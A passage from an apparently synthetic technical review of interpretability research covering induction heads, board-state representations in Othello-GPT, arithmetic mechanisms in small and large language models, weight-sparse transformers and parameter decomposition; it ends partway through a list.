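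The redundancy that Singh and colleagues found calls for some caution, because removing a few induction heads may do no harm if others can replace them. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of all heads, which makes such replacement less likely but doesn't rule it out. The function-vector heads they spared also have fairly high induction scores, so some may still use attention patterns that resemble induction.

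Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost most of that behaviour during training, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it. If so, induction heads could be important for developing few-shot learning even though a finished model barely depends on them for it.

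### How much of the original claim survives

There is strong evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning in small models without MLP layers, if in-context learning is defined as lower loss later in the text. Olsson and colleagues showed this directly with ablations, and their change to the architecture provides independent support.

For larger models, Yin and Steinhardt's tests provide some of the causal evidence that was missing, but they compare two kinds of head and don't establish that induction heads account for most of the effect. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head changed the loss measure no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues report strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute in small models with MLP layers. The cause of this disagreement isn't clear, because the two groups used different models, text and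 ablation methods, and when Yin and Steinhardt removed one kind of head, they kept any that also scored highly on the measure for the other kind.

The original hypothesis now looks wrong, or at least badly incomplete, as an explanation of few-shot learning in models with more than a billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues had warned that other composition-based mechanisms might form at the same time as induction heads and matter more in large models. They also said they couldn't reverse-engineer the heads that translate or match abstract patterns, because those heads read from MLP layers. The two-head circuit explains how a model can continue "urs" with "ley", but nobody has shown from the weights that the translation head works by a more abstract version of the same circuit.

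## Board-state representations in a transformer trained on Othello

Othello-GPT is a transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Researchers have found a representation of the board inside it, but only part of the mechanism that computes and uses that representation.

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Here is one end of a row:

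| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | empty | white | white | black | empty |
| After Black plays A | black | black | black | black | empty |

Black can play A because the black disc at D closes the line. If D were white and E still empty, nothing in this row would make A legal. Before Black's move, White could have used this row to play E, trapping D between E and C. Afterwards, no white disc is left to close the line. The same rule applies in all eight directions, and a move needs to trap discs in only one of them.

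A record of the game lists only the squares played. For this move it would contain "A" but not the flips at B and C. To find the legal moves, one has to reconstruct the colours of the discs from the whole list.

### A network that sees only lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on lists of Othello moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers with eight attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and about 25 million parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the modular addition transformer. Each of the 60 playable squares is a separate token, so nothing in the input indicates that A4 is next to B4, or even that there is a board.

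Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and the other on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They checked how often the network's top prediction was illegal, then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear one has a small hidden layer. The table gives each probe's error at its best layer.

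| Network | Illegal predictions | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation can't explain the low rate of illegal moves. A network trained without the games that open with C5, which are a quarter of all possible games, still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

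The nonlinear probe got about one square in 64 wrong on the model trained on synthetic games, which is the one later researchers usually call "Othello-GPT". The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network, so most of the computation that tracks flips must happen in the trained network rather than in the probe.

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited it:

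1. Give the network part of a game and choose a square, such as E6, where the probe reports a white disc.
2. Adjust the activations at the last position in small steps until the probe reports a black disc there.
3. Run the next layer and adjust its output in the same way, and so on up to the last layer.
4. Compare the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

They repeated the edit at each layer because later layers can still draw on unedited information. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original colour.

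If the edited board had ten legal moves, the researchers took the network's ten highest predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the edit. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The unreachable positions provide the better evidence because no list of legal moves produces them, so a network that had only learned which moves tend to follow which lists would have no basis for predicting the legal moves.

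Edits to the represented board also showed which squares mattered to a prediction. In the model trained on synthetic games, they were almost always the squares that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which makes sense because experts consider more than legality.

### Mine and yours

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe works on the same network if the labels are "mine", "yours" and empty instead of black, white and empty. "Mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

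The change matters because the players alternate. A black disc that never flips is "mine" on Black's turn, "yours" on White's turn, then "mine" again. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Then

colour = *m* × *t*

where +1 means black and −1 means white. If the network represents *m*, a linear probe for colour has to multiply two quantities, which a weighted sum can't do. Any fixed weight on *m* that gives the right colour on Black's turns gives the wrong one on White's. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, so it succeeded with the original labels.

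This also explains the linear colour probe's accuracy. The probe could identify empty squares without distinguishing the colours. On average, about 47% of squares are empty, and guessing the colour of the rest would be right half the time, giving an overall accuracy of about 74%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for that probe, 98.7% for the nonlinear one, and 99.6% for the linear probe with the new labels.

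Their baseline, a linear probe on an untrained network, was weak. It scored at most 37%, less than always answering "empty" would have. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, with summaries of the moves that don't simulate flips. Such a summary can still get part of the board right, because some discs keep the colour in which they were placed. The fullest one records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did and how many moves ago. The paper concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are relative to the player to move.

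*How High Is 0.6?* also reports how often the network's predictions are legal after a pass, which occurs when a player has no legal move and must skip a turn. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so a network that only counted odd and even moves would assign every disc to the wrong player after one. The network's predictions were legal in 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of those after a pass, so it probably does more than count moves.

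With the new labels, editing became much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the probe's direction for a square and added it to the residual stream at each layer:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

where α sets the size of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the earlier method's 0.12, and removing a disc left only 0.02. This is a more demanding test of the representation. The earlier method could move the activations anywhere that satisfied the probe, while this one works only if a single fixed direction has the predicted effect.

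### From moves to the board

The easiest part of the board to compute is which squares are empty, because a square stays occupied once someone plays on it. Nanda and colleagues traced this computation in the weights. Attention heads in the first layer carry the identity of each earlier move to the current position. For a move at A4, their output points almost directly away from the "A4 is empty" direction. The cosine similarity between the two averaged −0.862 over all 60 squares, where −1 would be exactly opposite. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% after them.

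Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the mine-and-yours labels. Another set of directions represents the discs that flipped on the latest move. Subtracting one of these directions changed the network's predictions much as expected, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction.

The network has to work out much of each board afresh. It has only eight layers, so it can't keep applying the latest flips to the previous board, as a person would, through a game of up to 60 moves. The board after move 20 is complete only in the later layers, but work on the board after move 21 has to start in the early layers, which can't read the later layers' results.

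The network can also find legal moves without first working out the whole board. From about the middle of the game, it often predicted all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first read the whole board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. When few squares remain empty, most of them may be legal moves, so simpler clues could be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits predict moves in parallel.

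This work recovered a board representation that the network uses and a circuit for one of the three possible states of a square. It did not explain how the network computes who owns each disc or how it derives legal moves from the completed board representation.

### Many local rules

A 2024 interim report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, addressed both questions by examining individual neurons. One neuron in the second layer follows roughly this rule: if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sensible because every move must trap at least one disc. If the player trapped discs along this row, those at B4 and C4 have just flipped, and the one at D4 may have closed the line. But if the player trapped discs only in another direction, the neuron makes the representation less accurate, and later layers have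 to correct it.

The researchers found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. A corner, for example, has 18, because a player can trap between one and six discs in each of three directions. They looked for neurons that were active exactly when the board contained any of a small group of patterns that make the same move legal. They scored each match with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, and found 610 neurons that scored above 0.99. Such neurons in just three of the layers covered 75% of the patterns.

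Ablating these neurons changed the output, but mostly by a small amount. Removing one from the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. Removing one from the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15%, so those neurons suppress moves. This may help the network spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves, as it must because the training games were random. The small effects in the middle layers could mean that other neurons compensate for the one removed, as happens with induction heads.

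Othello-GPT has to learn about each square separately because it lacks the built-in repetition of a convolutional network such as InceptionV1. The neuron for A4, for example, has a rule that works only in its own part of the board, whereas a programmer would write the rule of Othello once and apply it to every square and direction.

The researchers' best guess is that the network relies on many independent rules of this kind, although they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them. Their evidence for how the network computes the board is largely one rule traced in detail and the finding that a square's representation often wavers between layers before it settles. They proposed testing the account by rebuilding the network by hand from the rules they find, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves. If the account is right, the rebuilt network should also predict illegal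 moves on the same unusual boards as the original.

The word "heuristics" may make the solution sound worse than it is. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one commenter noted that a transformer has to check every square within a single run, so even a general rule would need a separate copy for each place it might apply. Someone replied that the network may already be close to the best solution its architecture allows. Another commenter suggested testing for grokking, to see whether further training would replace the local rules with something more general.

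Local rules are consistent with the earlier finding that the network represents the board. Many imperfect rules can together produce a very accurate representation, and the edits show that the network uses it, however it was formed. Researchers have reported similar collections of heuristics in language models that do arithmetic.

### Whether the network has a world model

Li and colleagues described a world model as an understandable model of the process that produces the training sequences. Their critics ask more of a world model than a representation that researchers can read with a probe and edit.

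Predicting legal moves is weak evidence on its own that a model tracks the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random doesn't track the board, but it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

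They therefore compared whole continuations of a game. If two lists of moves lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If the lists lead to different boards, the network should accept a continuation that is legal on only one board only after the list that leads to that board, which they call distinction. Precision falls when the network separates two boards by continuations that don't distinguish them, and recall falls when it misses continuations that do.

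| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When each of the network's moves had a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the version trained on synthetic games still completed 97% of games legally, while the version trained on championship games completed 5%.

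The paper's general conclusion is that networks that do well on the usual tests can have incoherent world models. That applies to the championship version, but the synthetic version, the subject of most of the interpretability work, passes almost perfectly. The paper also says the two perform similarly on earlier measures, which is hard to reconcile with the large gaps that Li and colleagues reported in illegal moves and probe errors. Part of the championship version's poor score may come from the scoring rule, which counts a move as accepted only if the network gives it a probability above 1%. A network that imitates experts would be expected to give less than that to a legal but terrible move. The scoring rule wouldn't explain the illegal games after random replacements.

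Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raise a more serious objection. They argue that a network that has learned the board should rely on it when learning something new. To test this, they randomly labelled every board 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few labelled games, and examined the predictions for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for games that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should vary independently. They scored both properties, with 1 being perfect and 0 uninformative.

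Training a transformer on Othello didn't make it better at treating the same board alike (it scored 0.70, compared with 0.71 for an untrained one), and made it clearly worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 compared with 0.84). The trained networks were also more likely to confuse two boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the board, it often got some discs wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They conclude that such networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find the next move.

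This is good evidence about their networks, but it may not apply fully to Othello-GPT. They report that every network's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time, although they also describe the rate as nearly 100%. Othello-GPT's rate is 99.99%. Learning the random labels is also an odd task, because to do well a network must treat the whole arrangement of 64 squares as a single item and ignore the order of the moves. A network could use every square to find legal moves and still not learn such labels easily.

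However, the probe results don't refute their conclusion. An accuracy of 99.6% per square allows about one wrong square in every four boards, and those errors could fall mainly on discs that don't affect the next move.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, defend the world-model claim with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, though the rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. To compare the models' internal representations, they linearly mapped one model's activations to another's, after which the similarity between pairs of models ranged from 69% to 97%.

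They consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes, but it is probably weaker. It compares the models only with each other, never with the actual board, so two models could agree because both represent the list of moves. The models had also seen only 20,000 games. Bart and Mistral, the most similar pair at 97%, still chose illegal moves about a third of the time after training on that many synthetic games, so their similarity can't mean that both represented the board accurately.

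In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small transformers on mixtures of Othello-like games with different rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another, nearly as well as that game's own probe. This suggests that the networks represent more than they need to find legal moves, since otherwise one might expect games with different rules to need different representations. When two games differed only in which token stood for which square, a single rotation of the activations turned one game's representation into the other's.

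*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on Sudoku represents the puzzle by the groups of cells to which the rules apply, rather than cell by cell as in Othello. A researcher who probed only for single cells might wrongly conclude that there was little to find, much as happened when researchers probed the Othello model for black and white pieces. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) re-examines a case from the 2024 paper, in which a transformer trained on taxi routes seemed to have an incoherent map of New York. It reports that the network does represent the streets accurately and uses them to navigate, and argues that neither behaviour nor representations alone can settle whether a network has a coherent world model.

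An experiment on the original network could help decide between the two positions. Researchers could train Othello-GPT further, on a few games, to predict whether the player to move has more discs than the opponent. If the network represents the whole board, the answer is close to a sum over the 64 "mine" and "yours" features, so it should learn the task much faster than an untrained network. If it tracks only enough of the board to find legal moves, it should make most of its mistakes when the result depends on discs that don't affect the next move. Vafa and colleagues tried a similar task, but used their own networks and black and white labels, which require the multiplication that the first linear probes could not do.

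## How large language models add, compared with the small networks

Researchers have studied addition in both small networks and language models with billions of parameters, so we can directly test whether a mechanism found in a small network reappears in a large one. The small transformer trained on modular addition places numbers on circles at several frequencies and combines them to score each answer. Language models also place numbers on circles, but the circles don't seem to account for all of how they add, and no one has explained a language model's addition as fully as the small network's.

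The tasks also differ. In the small network, sums wrap round at 113, so a circle represents them well. Ordinary sums keep growing, so a right answer and a wrong one can fall on the same point of a circle.

### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each number is a single token in these models, as in the small network.

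A Fourier transform of GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave's period is how far one has to count before it repeats. (In the network that adds modulo 113, frequency 14 has a period of about 8.) A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and one with period 10 separates numbers by their last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also included a period of 100, partly because that wave was strong too and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

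The vectors also contained a part that rose steadily with the number, like a position on a line. A circle stretched out along a line makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, so the researchers call four circles and a shared line a generalised helix:

vector for *a* = *C* × (*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), …, cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100))

*C* is a matrix of fitted constants that converts the nine entries in brackets into the 4,096 numbers of GPT-J's residual stream.

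To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on sums with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with the helix's approximation of the right number's vector. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit at the best layer, and how much other replacements raised it.

| Replacement | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vector for the right number | 8.34 | 100% |
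| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 82% |
| The nine directions that capture the most variation | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 | 37% |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. On three of five other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than the nine general directions, so the models probably represent numbers with further structure that addition doesn't need.

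The researchers then traced how GPT-J gets from two helices to an answer:

1. Each number's helix forms at that number's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few more heads, turn that helix into logits.

Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure with the Clock. As evidence for the third step, they show that the vectors at the last position fit a helix for *a* + *b*, and that inserting the fitted helix pushes the model towards the right answer. They couldn't isolate how the MLP layers combine the two helices, but suspect that the layers use the same trigonometric identities as the Clock. The Clock and the Pizza differ in how they combine the circles, so finding circles before and after that step doesn't show whether GPT-J uses the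 Clock, the Pizza or neither.

The helix helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. When the model gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, which suggests that a failure to carry was not the cause.

The periods suggest a better explanation. Suppose the four circles count equally and each scores a candidate by the cosine of its angle from the right answer. The right answer scores 4. A candidate that is off by 1 scores only about 1.1, but one that is off by 10 scores 3.8, because it lands on the same point as the right answer on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. In the small network, when candidates nearly tie at one key frequency, the others separate them. In the language model, three of the four periods divide 10, so only the longest circle and the line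 can separate answers that differ by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the matching pattern in GPT-J's logits, which rise and fall with a period of 10. The logits are also slightly higher for smaller answers, which would explain why GPT-J's answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high.

When the researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's number vectors and used only that line to add, they got fewer than 20% of sums below 100 right, although the line fitted the vectors very closely. GPT-J gets more than 80% of those sums right. A small error in position matters much more on a line that has to distinguish a hundred numbers than on a circle that has to distinguish only two or ten.

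### A rough sum and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. It finds two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path deals only with last digits. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

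Neither result alone determines the sum, because several numbers are near 92 and several end in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so together the two results give the correct sum.

One can work out how much error this method tolerates by treating it as a rule that picks the nearest number with the right last digit. (In the model, the paths presumably act by raising and lowering logits.)

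| Rough estimate | Nearest number ending in 5 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | 85 | 10 too low |
| 92 | 95 | none |
| 98 | 95 | none |
| 101 | 105 | 10 too high |

Any estimate from 91 to 99 gives the right answer, and one slightly outside that range gives an answer that is off by exactly 10. GPT-J, a different model, also typically errs by 10, but nobody has shown that it uses the same two paths. The method has no separate carrying step because the rough estimate already covers the tens.

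When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how the model computed 95 in this longer conversation too, and found the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it separately learned how to add during training. The schoolbook method it described is correct, but the description is not evidence of how the model adds.

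The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside sums written with a plus sign. One example is a list of academic references in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit.

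This intervention matters because the tracing is done on a substitute for the model. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. The researchers train a more interpretable component to approximate the MLP layers, then trace the computation through it. The method takes the attention patterns as given and leaves some of the model's activity as unexplained error. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism operates in some contexts, not as a measure of how often it does.

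### Many heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models have no single algorithm for arithmetic. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Their account resembles other researchers' account of Othello-GPT, in which many neurons each follow a simple local rule.

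One neuron in the smaller Llama model is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68 = 158, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as the first number being even. Each neuron contributes a little, and the right answer gets the highest logit because many of them raise it.

For each of the four basic operations, Nikankin and colleagues selected the 200 most important neurons in each of the last 16 layers, about 1.5% of each layer. These neurons were enough to produce correct answers when the researchers replaced the other neurons in those layers with their average activations. The researchers assigned 91% of the selected neurons to at least one type of heuristic. The test was fairly loose, since it required only about 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron most and the problems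 that fitted the heuristic.

Ablations gave better evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other sums. The researchers could also predict from the numbers in a sum which neurons it would depend on. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated heuristics.

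Slightly more heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, but the neurons implementing those heuristics gave the right answer less total support.

The heuristics also developed gradually. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the final set of neurons built up over time, and removing the relevant ones ruined accuracy at every stage. Nikankin and colleagues saw no sign of the switch from memorised answers to a general procedure that Nanda and colleagues found in the small network. But the earliest copy of Pythia-6.9B they examined could already do arithmetic well, so they could have missed an earlier switch.

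They think the waves give only a partial view of a more complicated mechanism. But the two accounts overlap more than this suggests. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a pattern with period 2, and one that responds to a particular last digit follows a pattern with period 10. The small network would also look like a collection of crude rules to someone who examined its neurons one at a time, because each neuron only responds to a wave in the two inputs. Its neurons count as one algorithm because Nanda and colleagues could write down what the neurons compute together. Nobody has done that for all the neurons a language model uses to add, and neurons that respond to a single range of results don't fit the wave description well.

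### Adding months with decimal arithmetic

Questions about months are closer to the small network's task because the calendar wraps around. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle with 12 positions. Someone who knew only the small network would expect the model to find "six months after August" by rotating six places around that circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a large language model asked which month is six months after August first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

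To locate the addition, they looked for a few directions in the residual stream that carry a particular quantity, such as the starting month, and copied the values along those directions from one question into another. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month this way with more than 95% accuracy. Just after it, accuracy was about 80 percentage points lower, and information about the answer had appeared. At the position where this happens, they couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25, too late for the model to have used it for the addition.

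The most direct evidence came from copying results between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied the result of a month question into an ordinary sum, the model output the predicted number in more than 60% of cases. It gave different numbers for 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so it hadn't yet reduced the total to a number from 1 to 12. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, this method recovered the correct total (30 for "twenty months after October", for instance) 63% of the time, which shows that the model had often added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

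The 60% includes answers that were too large by 100, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs the hundreds digit for months. The periods they found (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) are consistent with this. They all divide 100, so 14 and 114 lie at the same point on every circle.

They traced much of the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18. The neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and each group moves the output towards the sum's position on its own circle. Two neurons, for example, handle odd and even totals. Without them, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

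Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two readings of the residual stream, unlike the ReLU neurons of the small network. In 17 of the 28 neurons, on the questions about months, weekdays and hours, one reading depends on the starting point and the other on the number to add. In one neuron with period 5, the first reading is strong for starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the second is strong for additions of 6 or 11 hours, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. Multiplying the two identifies totals that also leave a remainder of 1. This explains the combining step in more detail than Kantamneni and Tegmark did. They found that the helix for the sum fitted Llama less well than the other models, and thought this could be due to its different MLP design. Their helix also left out periods 20 and 50, which may be part of the reason.

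Removing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that layer's MLP left accuracy at 86%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when both numbers were large, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods. To steer the model's answers with the waves alone, the researchers had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that the model also uses other information. They didn't study how later layers convert a total into a month, and they don't assume that other models work the same way.

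### What carries over from the small networks

The main points of comparison are these:

| | Modular addition transformer | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Position of a number | Several circles | Several circles and a line |
| Periods | Vary with the random starting weights | Tied to decimal digits |
| Wrapping round | Gives the right answer | Can cause errors of 10 or 100 |
| Other mechanisms | Memorised answers, which fade during training | Features for rough size, neurons for ranges of results |
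| Keeping only what the account describes | Halves the loss | Lowers accuracy |

The last row shows the most important difference. In the small network, the ten directions that the account predicts were enough on their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the closest test in a language model, using GPT-J. When they kept the most important 1% of its neurons and replaced the rest with averages, the model still completed 80% of the sums. When they also replaced the inputs to the remaining neurons with formulas based on the helix, performance fell to about three-quarters of that level. This is a good result for such a large model, but the formulas miss something the model needs. The test also left the attention heads unchanged.

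The small network was still useful because it gave researchers a mechanism to look for. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of the Clock from it, and might not otherwise have thought to apply a Fourier transform to a language model's number vectors. But the month experiments show why the mechanism is only a hypothesis about a language model until someone tests it there. Llama-3.1-8B represents the 12 months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add. When asked directly, it can't do arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, although a one-layer transformer can learn addition modulo 113 almost perfectly.

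All four studies also cover only a narrow part of what these models do with numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some models split numbers into separate digits, so they need extra steps to combine them.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that even the phrase "the addition circuit" is misleading, because it suggests one self-contained mechanism, whereas researchers have found "an interacting plurality". In Llama, no single circle determines the answer. For example, 14 sits at the same point as 4, 9 and 19 on the circle with period 5. In Claude, neither path determines the answer alone.

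They draw two warnings from this. Finding a crude heuristic doesn't show that a model lacks a reliable procedure, because the heuristic may be part of one, as Claude's rough estimate is. This weakens Nikankin and colleagues' contrast between heuristics and algorithms. Finding one sufficient circuit also doesn't show that the model always uses it, since other circuits may be able to do the same task.

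The argument is persuasive, but relying on several components doesn't by itself distinguish large models from small ones. The modular addition transformer also needs several frequencies, but researchers could identify all of them and check that little else mattered.

Queloz and Beckmann also treat Llama's shared mechanism as a reason to trust the model on new kinds of addition, provided that the mechanism is active and controls the output. The second condition is demanding. Llama gets 18% of the questions wrong even when adding 12 months or fewer, and a correct total inside the model doesn't help if later layers turn it into the wrong month.

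## Attempts at complete explanations of larger networks

The studies of addition in language models each explain only one behaviour of the model. Other researchers have tried to explain more of a network, either by training networks that are easier to understand or by using a program to split a trained network into simple parts. Their networks are tiny compared with current language models, but most are far larger than the modular addition transformer.

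### Transformers with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so a feature can easily spread over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages features from spreading over many neurons.

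The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that still performed well when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

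The clearest example is a circuit that closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's output to the current position, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value a single one.

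The circuit has 12 components joined by nine weights. The two neurons and the parts of the head that use them have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even in this case the description doesn't cover what most of the connections do.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one to the circuit. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the averaging step, because the researchers predicted an error outside the examples they had used to find the circuit. Their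 simplified description leaves out 48 MLP neurons and 11 attention channels in the circuit.

They are less sure of a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, and describe it as only partially interpretable.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. Setting more of the weights to zero gave simpler circuits but worse predictions. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had simpler circuits and made better predictions, but keeping circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

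The researchers have also begun to use sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing ordinary model. When they switched the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to carry the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

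### Splitting weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary network that has already finished training. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each part takes the component of the incoming activations *x* along one direction, *v*, and outputs another direction, *u*, multiplied by that number, *v*ᵀ*x*. It contributes nothing when the activations have no component along *v*. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

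Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements:

- The parts add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few parts as possible.
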